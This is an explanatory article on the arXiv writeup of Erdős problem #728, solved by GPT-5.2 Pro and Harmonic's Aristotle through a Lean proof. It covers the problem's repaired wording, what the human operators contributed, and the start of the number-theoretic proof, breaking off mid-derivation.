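# The arXiv paper on Erdős problem #728, presented as the first Erdős problem solved autonomously by AI

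## What is the paper, and who and what produced the result?

Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) is a short paper in number theory, the study of whole numbers. Its only author, Nat Sothanaphan, is a software engineer who posted it on January 12, 2026 to arXiv, the public repository where mathematicians share papers, usually before journal publication. The subtitle, "a writeup of Aristotle's Lean proof", is accurate. The proof already existed as computer code, and Sothanaphan turned it into mathematics that people can read. Two AI systems had produced the proof: GPT-5.2 Pro, from OpenAI, and Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, operated them.

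The paper attracted attention mostly because, in its abstract, Sothanaphan calls #728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". The theorem is about factorials. The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! is 24. The theorem is that there are infinitely many triples of whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! without remainder and a + b exceeds n by an amount comparable to the logarithm of n. This gap, a + b − n, is written k in the paper.

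"Comparable" here means precisely that, for any two positive constants, the first smaller than the second, there are infinitely many triples whose gap lies between the first constant times log n and the second constant times log n. With the constants 1 and 2, and n near a million, the gap would have to fall between about 14 and about 28. A further condition ensures that a and b are each a substantial fraction of n but not too close to n.

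Sothanaphan replaced the original paper on January 13 and again on January 15, and he kept revising it after that, so anyone quoting it should check which version they have. The January 15 version has 14 pages and one figure. The number theorist Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work uses similar methods, cites a fourth version in *Remarks on the middle binomial coefficient*.

### Erdős problems and the site that collects them

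Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who lived for years out of a suitcase, staying with friends and working with whoever was there. He posed problems throughout his papers and letters, often offering a cash prize for a solution. The prizes ranged from a token $10 to thousands of dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Other mathematicians have also left famous questions, but Erdős left many hundreds. The research group Epoch AI explains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that this is why "Erdős problem" became a category of its own.

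For a long time, nobody had collected Erdős's problems in one place. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved and which had been forgotten. In early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put it online as the Erdős Problems site. Each problem has a number, a statement, some remarks on its history and a status. The number 728 is Bloom's label and doesn't reflect when Erdős asked the question or how much he cared about it.

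Bloom says in the site's FAQ that he often found Erdős's phrasing hard to follow and sometimes rewrote it, and he asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. He always includes a question that Erdős put on a published list of problems or offered money for, but he usually leaves out a "can this be improved?" at the end of a long technical lemma. A few entries are other people's problems that Erdős liked and repeated.

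In August 2025 Bloom added a comment thread to every problem. Quanta Magazine describes the community that formed there as unusually open, with a customer-service worker who had most of a master's degree able to argue over a proof with one of the most famous mathematicians alive. The story of #728 mostly took place in one of these threads, where participants announced proofs, argued over what Erdős had meant and looked for earlier solutions.

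According to Epoch AI, the site held 1,217 problems by September 2026, of which 652 remained unsolved. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts a snapshot of the site's database from October 17, which has 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved.

An "open" label on the site means that Bloom and the people who help him know of no solution, though one may exist. The page of an open problem, such as Bloom's *Erdős Problem #486*, carries a disclaimer that the status reflects the owner's current belief and that he may have missed relevant literature. Bloom also advises readers not to assume that a problem listed as unsolved is in fact unsolved, and to search before investing serious effort. From the start of 2024 through August 2025, the status of 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were already years old. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced an AI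 solution to another problem, #333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

Calling a problem "open" also doesn't imply that anyone has tried very hard to solve it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Bloom make this point in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a test for AI systems built from 68 of the site's hardest and most interesting problems. They write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, had been forgotten until the site revived them, and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. They make exceptions for a few famous problems, but don't name #728 among them.

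### GPT-5.2 Pro, Lean and Aristotle

GPT-5.2 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to what a user types. It was OpenAI's most capable model when the proof appeared, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. By September 2026, Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. People use these models through OpenAI's chat app, ChatGPT, which is why some accounts credit "ChatGPT" with the proof.

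When asked for a proof, a model of this kind answers in sentences and formulas, as a mathematician would. Mathematicians call a proof informal if it is written in human language, as most published proofs are. A wrong argument from a language model can look just like a right one, so somebody has to read it closely enough to tell. This is an obstacle for an amateur like Liam Price, who worked with Barreto and says he doesn't have the mathematical understanding to verify the solutions he gets from these models.

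Lean offers a way round this. It is a programming language, created by Leonardo de Moura, in which a person or a machine can write a proof that a computer then checks step by step. Writing a statement or a proof in Lean is called formalizing it. New proofs can build on facts that others have already formalized in Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", in which mathematicians fall back on authors they know and journals they trust because no researcher can personally check every result that new work depends on. A Lean proof makes it far less important who wrote it. But the computer only checks the proof of the formal statement, which is the Lean version of the question, and a person still has to judge whether that statement matches the intended question.

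Lean code can also be very long and hard to read. An extreme case is another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, which an OpenAI model resolved in May 2026. The proof in ordinary language took 18 pages. Epoch AI reports that the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove from scratch a deep theorem that the 18-page version could cite. The #728 proof was not such an extreme case, but Sothanaphan's work was needed because its Lean code was still harder to read than prose.

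Aristotle writes Lean proofs. Its makers, signing as the Harmonic Team (2025), reported in *Aristotle* that it had achieved the equivalent of a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by producing correct formal solutions to five of the six problems. Its core is a search that takes Lean code with missing proofs, each marked by the word "sorry", and tries to fill them in. A language model proposes each step, and Lean shows what remains to be proved after it.

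For harder theorems, Aristotle runs the search inside an outer loop. It first drafts an informal proof and breaks it into a chain of lemmas, or small intermediate results. It then states each lemma in Lean, corrects whatever Lean rejects, and searches for proofs. If it can't prove some of the lemmas, it keeps the ones it has proved, revises the rest and repeats the process. A user who already has an informal proof can supply it as a guide, as Barreto did with the argument from GPT-5.2 Pro.

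Aristotle can fill in steps missing from the proof it is given and work around steps that are wrong, so it does more than translate somebody else's proof into code sentence by sentence. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's argument contained minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically. In the abstract, Sothanaphan credits the proof to the combination of the two systems, which seems the fairest description.

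### The people

Barreto and Price, both in their early twenties, became friends in the summer of 2025 on a chat server devoted to AI. Barreto studies mathematics. Price, who posts on the Erdős Problems site as Leeham, took some mathematics at college but left before finishing. Late that year they began giving randomly chosen open problems from the site to a free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher then bought each of them a subscription to encourage them, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Neither Barreto nor Price is an author of the paper on #728. Sothanaphan's abstract names Barreto alone as the operator, while Quanta Magazine says he and Price found the solution together. Barreto made the announcements in the thread and answered the questions about how the proof was produced.

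Two other people worked on the proof after it was found. Boris Alexeev, whom Bloom thanks as one of the site's most important contributors, ran Aristotle again to get a simpler version. Sothanaphan then wrote the paper. He had no part in prompting the systems that found the proof, and came to it through the site, where he has posted more comments than anyone else.

The remaining people assessed the result in different ways. A forum member known only as KoishiChan, who had previously found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly been first to solve, looked for one here and found none. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, is probably the best-known mathematician now working, and most people outside the forum heard the news through him. In a series of posts, he called the result a milestone and wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after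 some feedback on a first attempt. Bloom owns the site and decides how it displays the status of each problem.

A handful of people who knew the subject discussed in public whether #728 counted as solved, and as solved by AI, and came to agree. There was no formal procedure or committee to rule on either question, which is presumably why the abstract has the phrase "regarded as".

### Four products that are easy to confuse

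There were at least four proof documents, although news reports tend to refer to "the proof" as if there were only one. The documents differ in who or what produced them and in how far a reader can rely on a computer's check.

| Product | What made it | Who directed the work | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal argument | GPT-5.2 Pro | Barreto, with Price | Prose and formulas |
| First Lean proof | Aristotle, guided by the informal argument | Barreto | Code that Lean has checked |
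| Simplified Lean proof | Aristotle, starting from the first Lean proof | Alexeev | Code that Lean has checked |
| Writeup | Sothanaphan and ChatGPT, working from the simplified Lean proof | Sothanaphan | Prose and formulas |

This table slightly simplifies the history. Barreto's first announcement, on January 4, concerned a reading of the problem that the forum decided was not quite the intended one, so the informal argument and the Lean proof each had an earlier version that settled less.

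The proof was first written in prose, then turned into code and simplified. Sothanaphan wrote the paper's account from Alexeev's code rather than by polishing the original prose, so the quality of its explanations is poor evidence of how well GPT-5.2 Pro explains things. The computer checked only the two pieces of code. If Sothanaphan had made an error in his account, the theorem would still stand, because the Lean proof does not depend on the paper.

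ChatGPT also had two separate roles. Barreto gave the problem to an OpenAI model, which returned an argument. Later, Sothanaphan used ChatGPT to help him explain a finished proof. A claim that ChatGPT "wrote the proof" could refer to either, but only the first is relevant to whether AI solved the problem.

Press coverage blurs these distinctions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2 Pro proved a "tightened version" of the problem on January 4, which combines that day's announcement with the stronger result that Aristotle completed on January 6. Quanta Magazine also dates the solution to January 4, and goes straight from Barreto's use of Aristotle to Sothanaphan's writeup, omitting the simplified proof in between. A few paragraphs after its account of the proof, The Decoder quotes Tao's remark that the text was still "somewhat clunky". Tao was describing the readable versions that forum members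 had extracted from the Lean code, not the argument that GPT-5.2 Pro had given Barreto.

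## What does problem #728 ask, and why did its wording have to be repaired?

When Barreto took up problem #728, the version on the Erdős Problems site began with two small positive constants, C and ε (the Greek letter epsilon). The question was whether there are infinitely many whole numbers a, b and n for which

- a and b are each at least εn,
- a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and
- a + b is greater than n + C log n.

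If ε is 0.01, the first condition means that a and b must each be at least 1% of n. The second condition is easier to understand with n fixed at 10 and b at 5 while a varies.

| a | Gap, a + b − n | n!(a + b − n)! divided by a!b! |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 42 |
| 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 |

Only a = 8 fails, since 4.5 is not a whole number. But the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so if C is 1 the gap must be at least 3, which leaves only a = 9 and a = 10. Both work for reasons unrelated to the difficulty Erdős had in mind, as explained below.

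The logarithm rises by only about 2.3 each time n becomes ten times larger, reaching about 6.9 when n is a thousand and 20.7 when n is a billion. The gap therefore has to keep growing with n, but it can remain a tiny fraction of n.

The question is equivalent to whether the binomial coefficient "N choose k" can divide "N choose a", where N is a + b and k is the gap. "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k objects out of N, and it equals N! divided by k!(N − k)!. Since N − k is n, "N choose k" is N!/(k!n!), and "N choose a" is N!/(a!b!). Dividing the second by the first gives n!k!/(a!b!), the same quotient as before. In the table row with a = 7, "12 choose 7" is 792 and "12 choose 2" is 66, and 792 divided by 66 is 12.

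### Where the question came from

In 1968 Erdős published a simpler problem, "Aufgabe 557", in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*. He proved that if a!b! divides n!, without the extra factor (a + b − n)!, then a + b is at most n + O(log n), which means n plus some fixed multiple of log n.

We can prove this by counting factors of 2. The exponent of 2 in n! is n minus the number of 1s in n written in binary. For example, 10 is 1010 in binary, so 10! has 10 − 2 = 8 factors of 2. If a!b! divides n!, it can't have more factors of 2 than n!, and rearranging this inequality shows that the gap is at most the total number of 1s in a and b written in binary. Neither a nor b can exceed n, so neither has more binary digits than n. When n is a million, which has 20 binary digits, the gap is at most 40. In general, it can't be much more than 2.9 times log n.

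Erdős also observed that gaps of this order do occur, so his bound was the best possible apart from the constant.

He came back to the subject seven years later with Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. Their paper, *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)* (Erdős, Graham and colleagues, 1975), is mainly about which primes divide this middle binomial coefficient. Near the end, in what they called "a few random remarks", they recalled the 1968 bound and wondered whether it was due only to small primes, a question the site now lists separately as #729. Then they posed #728 in two sentences. Suppose that a and b are both greater than εn and that a + b is greater than n + c log n. Can n!(a + b − n)!/(a!b!) be a whole number?

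They didn't explain the extra factor, but counting factors of 2 again suggests why it is interesting. If the gap is k, then k! contributes k factors of 2, minus the number of 1s in k written in binary, which is almost exactly what n! lacked. This removes the obstacle behind the 1968 bound, so the gap no longer obviously has to be small.

### Solutions that avoid the difficulty

The literal question is far too easy. If a = b = n, the gap is n, which is much bigger than C log n, and both sides of the divisibility condition are n!n!. More generally, if a = n, the gap is b and both sides are n!b! for any b, as in the last row of the table. In the binomial form, "N choose k" and "N choose a" are then the same number.

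The team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, found a more elaborate family. Choose any n and any whole number w, and set

a = n + w + 1 and b = (n + w + 1)!/n! − 1.

This choice of b makes a! equal to n!(b + 1). Multiplying by b! gives a!b! = n!(b + 1)!. The gap is b + w + 1, which is at least b + 1, so (b + 1)! divides the factorial of the gap and the condition holds. For example, when n = 2 and w = 1, a is 4, b is 11, and the gap and the quotient are both 13.

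Requiring a and b to be smaller than n removes every solution so far, but it isn't enough. If b = n − 1 and a is a divisor of n, the gap is a − 1, and the quotient n!(a − 1)! / (a!(n − 1)!) simplifies to n/a, which is a whole number because a divides n. The divisor has to be large, since a must be at least εn, but n/2 works for any even n. For example, when n is a million, a = 500,000 and b = 999,999 give a quotient of 2. The gap is 499,999, while log n is only about 14. The row of the table with a = 9 is this solution for n = 10, with a and b swapped.

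These examples work because a or b is so close to n, or so far above it, that the factorials cancel, and they give no insight into how prime factors are distributed in factorials.

### The two repairs

The forum settled on two changes. One was to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, which keeps them a fixed proportion below n and so excludes b = n − 1 once n is large. Sothanaphan mentions this kind of restriction in the paper's introduction, but the theorem in the first version omits it.

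This new condition makes the old one unnecessary. Since a + b is greater than n, b is greater than n − a, which is at least εn when a is at most (1 − ε)n. The same argument works with a and b exchanged.

The four experienced mathematicians may well have left out the upper limit because they were thinking of gaps about the size of log n, as in the 1968 result. For such gaps, their lower limit was enough, because if b is at least εn, a can't be much above (1 − ε)n. The wording goes wrong only because "greater than n + c log n" also allows enormous gaps. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page with a Lean version of the question, repairs the wording by limiting the gap to C′ log n for a second constant C′. For large n, this also removes all the trivial solutions above.

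The other change was to let C be any size. Capping a and b was not enough, because the paper that posed the question already answers it for small C. A few lines before asking it, Erdős and colleagues remark that (2n)!/(n![n + c log n]!) is a whole number for almost all n, where the square brackets mean rounding down. They omit the proof as fairly simple. For a small enough constant, this gives infinitely many cases in which a!b! divides the larger factorial alone, and so also divides its product with the extra factor. In these cases a and b are both close to half of 2n, so the cap does not rule them out.

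In an appendix, Sothanaphan shows that for solutions of this shape, almost every n works if C is below about 0.72, and almost none does if C is above that. When C is above about 2.9, the factors of 2 rule out every choice of a and b for large n unless the extra factor is present. The extra factor is therefore needed only if the question covers all C rather than just small C.

The 1975 paper gives some support to this reading. The words "small" and "infinitely many" appear in the site's version of the question but not in the original. Shortly before the question, the paper uses c for a constant large enough that a!b! cannot divide n!, and the question immediately before is about "every c". This isn't conclusive, since the paper also uses c for a constant at which divisibility does occur. But it would have been strange to ask whether something "can happen" just after saying that it happens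 for almost all n.

With both repairs, the question is whether, for every positive C and all sufficiently small ε, there are infinitely many a, b and n such that a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and a + b − n exceeds C log n.

### Is restating a question mathematical work?

People repaired the wording, which took some mathematics, though much less than proving the theorem. Someone had to find the trivial solutions, notice that a simple cap at n would allow more of them, and know the older results well enough to see that a small constant made the question easy. Each step takes only a few lines of algebra once someone has thought of it. None of these steps indicates how to find a, b and n that satisfy the repaired conditions.

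They also had to judge what Erdős meant, which can't be proved. A restatement that is too weak is still trivial, and one that is too strong may be false or a different problem. Tao wrote that Erdős's statement was misformulated and that a version in the intended spirit had emerged only "in the last few months". Until then, anyone who looked at #728 could have dismissed it as trivial or spent time guessing at its meaning.

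Other open problems have needed similar repairs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, divides faulty statements into three types. In some, the translation into Lean is wrong. In others, the original is accurate but leaves details unstated. In the rest, the original doesn't express what its author intended, and #728 seems to be one of these. The project has corrected 291 faulty statements, and at least 83% of the errors were in translation. Errors in the original are the hardest for a Lean expert to fix without knowing the subject.

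The same paper describes the repair of another Erdős problem, #978, about whether the values of a polynomial f avoid divisibility by high powers. Repeated attempts to write it in Lean showed that the original question needed several more assumptions, including that a number k in it is not a power of two. Software can help expose such defects. The project regularly runs AlphaProof on its statements, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find that a statement was wrong. Such a run can turn up results like the AlphaProof team's family of solutions to #728, but deciding what the question should have been is a separate task.

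By Sothanaphan's account, forum participants were still debating the wording after Barreto announced a first proof on January 4, and they counted that proof as only a partial result. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) accordingly classifies the #728 result as an affirmative answer to a "strengthened formulation", while noting that the original was ambiguous. The restatement made the task harder for the AI systems rather than fitting the question to the existing proof, and it gave them a definite target, which Barreto put to GPT-5.2 Pro the next day.

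## How did the AI systems reach the proof, and what did people contribute?

Barreto began working on Erdős problems in earnest in November 2025, after seeing that Harmonic had used Aristotle to solve part of one. He told Varsity, the Cambridge student newspaper, that he thought some of the easier problems might be "within reach of an undergrad". By early December he had solved a number theory problem from the site without AI and had a partial result on another. After that, he and Price started trying AI systems on the problems.

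By Christmas the two had a working procedure. An OpenAI model wrote a proof in ordinary language, Barreto gave it to Aristotle, and Aristotle turned it into Lean. They used this procedure to solve #333, which Erdős turned out to have settled himself. The Lean check could not catch this mistake, because it can show that a proof is correct but not that it is new. Ten days later Barreto announced a proof of #728, which they had reached in much the same way.

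### January 4 to 6

The fullest account of the next three days is in an appendix to the paper, where Sothanaphan tells "the story of this proof". Readers can compare the public part of his account with the original comments in the thread for #728. The rest took place in Barreto's private sessions with the two AI systems, for which Sothanaphan presumably relied on Barreto's reports.

On January 4, Barreto announced that Aristotle had produced a Lean proof from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Sothanaphan doesn't specify which version of the problem this settled, but it was probably the one in which the constant C is small, as in the site's wording at the time. Sothanaphan calls the next step an upgrade, which fits a move from small C to every C. A trivial solution such as a = n would have been a poor starting point for that step, since its cancellation doesn't help with the repaired question.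 If this guess is right, the first proof covered roughly what Erdős and his co-authors had stated without proof in 1975, and people on the forum had good reason to want more.

People in the forum judged that this was only a partial result. As far as Sothanaphan's account shows, neither AI system had questioned the problem's wording. Without the forum's judgment, the work might have ended on January 4 with a correct proof that didn't resolve the intended problem.

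On January 5, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version that participants had now identified as the real problem. The model replied that it could, and Aristotle used this new response to produce a formal proof of the full result on January 6.

The result of that last step is the easiest part of the story to verify, because Alexeev's simplified version of the proof is in a public repository and anyone with Lean can check it. But the check can't show where the ideas came from, since Lean would accept the same file if a person had thought of every lemma in it.

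It also can't show how the two systems divided the work. According to The Decoder, Aristotle fixed minor errors, but these could have been in GPT-5.2 Pro's argument of January 4 or the one of January 5, and the paper reproduces neither. Aristotle may have corrected a few constants or supplied a missing lemma. The difference affects how much credit GPT-5.2 Pro deserves, but not whether AI solved the problem.

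By making the repairs, Aristotle also did work that people have had to do in other cases. In April 2026 Price used a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, to solve #1196, a better-known problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had worked on that problem, told Scientific American that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it. Sothanaphan doesn't describe an expert doing this for #728 before GPT-5.2 Pro's output went to Aristotle.

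The subject of #728 made this easier. Castelvecchi (2026) explains in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that only a limited range of mathematics can be written in Lean so far. The proof of #728 uses fairly elementary number theory, and Mathlib already contained an important theorem it depends on, about carries in addition.

### Did a person supply an idea?

Around the time of the second proof, some people in the forum came to believe that it was based on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not autonomous. Barreto replied that this was a misunderstanding and that nobody had provided such an observation. Sothanaphan accepts this as settling the matter, and adds that Tao helped strengthen the consensus by vouching for the result's autonomy. He doesn't say who had believed otherwise, or what the observation was supposed to be.

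It was easy to suspect that a person had supplied an idea for the second attempt. Between the first attempt and the second, several people who knew the subject had discussed the problem in public, and one of their remarks could have ended up in Barreto's next prompt. Barreto could also have supplied an idea himself. He had already solved one Erdős problem in number theory by hand, and according to Varsity he was obsessively reading new research in the field by the age of seventeen.

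Barreto did pass on something from the discussion, since he asked about the version of the problem that had come out of it. Telling the model that C has to be allowed to take any value only changes what it must prove. But telling it, for example, that the extra factor (a + b − n)! makes up for most of the missing small primes would have been a step toward the proof. (This example is invented and isn't the observation that people in the forum had in mind.) Barreto's denial concerns this second kind of help.

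The direct evidence for this is Barreto's word. The paper links to several ChatGPT conversations, but Sothanaphan doesn't present any of them as the session that found the proof. Barreto also had something to gain. He had announced #333 as, to the best of his knowledge, the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously before any human, and #728 gave him a second chance at that distinction. But he had admitted that the #333 claim was mistaken and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully, which is some reason to trust him.

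Tao's support may not be independent evidence of what happened in the session. Sothanaphan doesn't say that Tao saw the prompts, and if he didn't, he was judging Barreto's explanation credible. Tao's phrase, "more or less autonomously", is also slightly more careful than the wording of Sothanaphan's abstract.

Tao's wording seems better, because even asking whether the argument could be extended gave the model a slight hint that the approach was worth keeping. A model given the repaired problem from scratch would not have had that hint. The hint contained no mathematical idea, so the result still counts as autonomous in the sense the forum cared about, but the model didn't get from the problem to the final proof entirely on its own.

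Later results make Barreto's account easier to believe. According to Sothanaphan, AI autonomously solved two related problems, #729 on January 10 and #401 on January 11. This isn't strong evidence, because modifications of the #728 argument, which was public by then, solve both. The solution to #1196 is better evidence. Price got it from a single prompt, without knowing the problem's history, and Scientific American reports that it used a formula nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. By comparison, it isn't very surprising that a model released some months earlier could extend its own argument about factorials without a mathematician's help.

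### Which OpenAI model found the argument?

Accounts of the proof don't all name the same model. Sothanaphan, Quanta Magazine and The Decoder credit GPT-5.2 Pro, but Google DeepMind's page on the problem credits "Barreto and ChatGPT-5.2". OpenAI's standard GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro are different models, so this could be more than a difference in wording. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 found the argument and GPT-5.2 Pro only made it presentable.

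That doesn't fit Sothanaphan's account, in which GPT-5.2 Pro did much more than formatting. It produced the informal argument behind the first Lean proof, and on January 5 Barreto asked it a mathematical question about "its argument". The answer became the basis for Aristotle's second run. "ChatGPT-5.2" is probably a loose name for whichever version of the model Barreto was using. The credit also leaves out Aristotle.

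The standard model may have played some part in an earlier draft. Varsity names ChatGPT-5.2 as the source of the pair's solution to #333. Only a record of the original session could rule this out. The standard model's involvement would change how we divide the credit between two OpenAI models, but it wouldn't increase the human contribution.

### How Barreto and Price prompted the models

Sothanaphan reports the content of only one prompt for #728, the question about upgrading the argument, and he paraphrases it. The rest of what we know about the prompting comes from interviews in which Barreto and Price described their general habits.

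They realized early on that GPT-5.2 wouldn't make much progress if they told it that a problem's answer wasn't known. So they learned to word their prompts in a way that Barreto described to Quanta Magazine as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". They were working on batches of Erdős problems in December, only weeks before #728, so they may well have done the same for #728. But Quanta doesn't say so, and nobody has linked any particular wording to this problem.

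If they did use this trick, it wouldn't make the proof less autonomous, since a false statement about difficulty doesn't help anyone prove a theorem about factorials. But it might have been necessary, and knowing how to get the model to try was part of the human contribution. If Barreto is right about the trick's effect, someone who entered the same problem and described it as unsolved could have gotten no proof.

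Price's main habit is to ask a chatbot for a solution and then give that solution to a fresh instance of the chatbot to check, repeating the process until he has something that looks workable. The fresh instance doesn't have the conversation that led to the solution, so it has to assess the argument as written. Castelvecchi describes a similar routine that both men use, in which ChatGPT looks for errors in its own proof and tries again until it reports that the proof seems correct. He warns that language models still miss many errors and also report errors that aren't there.

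Quanta points out that Price was doing by hand what AI companies have built software to do automatically. Copying text from one chat window to another takes patience but no understanding of the proof. Neither article says that the pair used this routine on #728. It would have mattered less there than for a proof written only in prose, because Aristotle's output had to pass Lean's check anyway. The main benefit would have been to avoid running Aristotle on a hopeless argument.

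We also don't know how they chose #728. They started with problems picked at random, but Varsity says they "eventually identified a promising candidate problem", which was #333. Both could be true if they tried many problems and then concentrated on the ones where the model's answer looked good. In that case, their choice would have depended much more on the model's output than on their own mathematical taste.

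### What people did, and what they have not disclosed

The table lists what people did between the choice of the problem and the formal proof of January 6. It leaves out the later work of simplifying the proof, searching for earlier solutions and writing the paper.

| What people did | Who did it | What the accounts above don't tell us |
|---|---|---|
| Chose #728 | Barreto and Price | Whether they picked it at random or for a reason |
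| Prompted GPT-5.2 Pro for a proof | Barreto, with Price | The wording, and how many tries it took |
| Passed the argument to Aristotle | Barreto | Whether he edited it first |
| Judged the first result to be partial and settled the intended question | Participants in the thread | How much each person contributed |
| Asked whether the argument could be upgraded | Barreto | The exact wording and the model's full reply |
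| Passed the new response to Aristotle | Barreto | Whether he edited it, and how many runs Aristotle needed |

The judgment in the fourth row took the most mathematical knowledge, because people had to see that a correct proof did not answer the intended question. Most of the other steps took persistence and some experience with the tools. Barreto is modest about his part, telling Varsity that "anyone interested in these problems could have done this", but someone without his background might have found it harder to follow the forum's objection and turn it into a new question for the model.

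Sothanaphan writes that Aristotle's input was "based on" GPT-5.2 Pro's argument in both the first and second runs, which could mean that Barreto pasted in the argument unchanged or that he tidied it up. The difference matters because correcting a typo would be harmless, but filling a hole in the reasoning would be a mathematical contribution. Barreto states that no human observation went into the second result. If that is accurate, it rules out the more serious kind of edit there.

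It is also unknown whether GPT-5.2 Pro searched the web while working on the problem. ChatGPT has a search function, and by January 5 the thread contained a discussion of what a full solution would need to prove. Even if the model had found a human idea online, Barreto could truthfully say that he had given it none. No evidence shows that the model found one, but a full record of the session would probably settle the question.

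The number of problems Barreto and Price tried affects how much the proof tells us about GPT-5.2 Pro's ability to solve others. If they had tried only #728, their success would suggest that the model could solve a good share of the open problems on the site. If they had tried two hundred problems before this one worked, the proof would be just as valid, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model could solve the next one. Quanta Magazine reports that they worked in batches, so they tried more than one problem, but it doesn't give a figure.

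Tao has warned that people rarely report their failures with these tools, which makes success rates hard to judge. According to The Decoder, he estimated around the time of the #728 proof that only one or two percent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal human help. A team led by Google DeepMind did report how many problems it had tried. In January 2026, it described running Gemini, Google's language model, on 700 problems that the site listed as open. The effort solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. By Tao's estimate, a set of that size would contain 7 to 14 solvable problems.

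The cost of the #728 proof is also unknown. Neither Sothanaphan nor the press reports give the amount of computing either system used or the cost of running Aristotle. By January the pair were presumably using their gift subscriptions, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have cost them nothing. For comparison, a second Google DeepMind team reported in May that its most capable AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

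## How does the proof work?

Sothanaphan's Theorem 1 answers the question with both repairs made. It also puts an upper bound on the gap, which the repaired question didn't require. For any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many triples in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, and the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n.

The proof shows that the divisibility holds if doubling a certain number m produces enough carries in every prime base. This happens automatically in large bases but can fail in small ones. A counting argument shows that it fails for very few m, so a suitable m must exist.

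### From factorials to binomial coefficients

The proof uses only triples with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where m is a whole number and k is a much smaller whole number. The gap, a + b − n, is then k. Google DeepMind's page on the problem describes the same shape as b = n/2 and a = n/2 + O(log n).

This choice satisfies the ε condition. Since b is exactly half of n and a is only slightly more than half, both lie between εn and (1 − ε)n for any ε below 1/2, provided m is large enough compared with k. Checking this takes one line of the proof, although the condition caused a lot of trouble when people were repairing the question.

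With these values, n!(a + b − n)! divided by a!b! is

(2m)! k! / ((m + k)! m!).

This is also what we get by dividing "2m choose m" by "m + k choose k", because the first is (2m)!/(m!m!) and the second is (m + k)!/(m!k!). So the divisibility condition becomes

"m + k choose k" divides "2m choose m".

The middle binomial coefficient, "2m choose m", is the largest entry in its row of Pascal's triangle. It doesn't depend on k, so this form is easier to work with than the general one, where both binomial coefficients change with the gap.

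For m = 5 and k = 2, the triple is n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5, which is a row of the earlier table. In the new form, "7 choose 2" is 21, "10 choose 5" is 252, and the quotient is again 12. The divisibility fails for m = 4 and k = 2, since "6 choose 2" is 15, "8 choose 4" is 70, and 15 does not divide 70.

### Legendre's formula and Kummer's theorem

One whole number divides another exactly when no prime appears more often in the first number's prime factorization than in the second's. The p-adic valuation of a number is the exponent of the prime p in its factorization. For example, the 2-adic valuation of 12 is 2, because 12 = 2² × 3, and its 5-adic valuation is 0. The proof therefore has to show that, for every prime p, the p-adic valuation of "m + k choose k" is at most that of "2m choose m".

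Legendre's formula gives the valuation of a factorial. The exponent of p in N! is

⌊N/p⌋ + ⌊N/p²⌋ + ⌊N/p³⌋ + …,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The first term counts the multiples of p up to N. Each multiple of p² contributes a second factor of p, which the second term counts, and so on. For 10! and p = 2 this gives 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, as the binary method did earlier.

Kummer's theorem, from 1852, converts this into a statement about digits. For "2m choose m" it is that the p-adic valuation equals the number of carries when we add m to itself in base p. Pomerance, in *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, derives it from Legendre's formula in a few lines, and the argument is even shorter when the two numbers we are adding are the same. By Legendre's formula, the valuation of "2m choose m" is the sum of the terms

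⌊2m/p^j⌋ − 2⌊m/p^j⌋

over j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each term is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when m leaves a remainder of at least half of p^j on division by p^j. That remainder is the number formed by the last j digits of m in base p. If it is at least half of p^j, doubling it gives p^j or more, which means a carry out of the j-th column. So the sum counts the carries.

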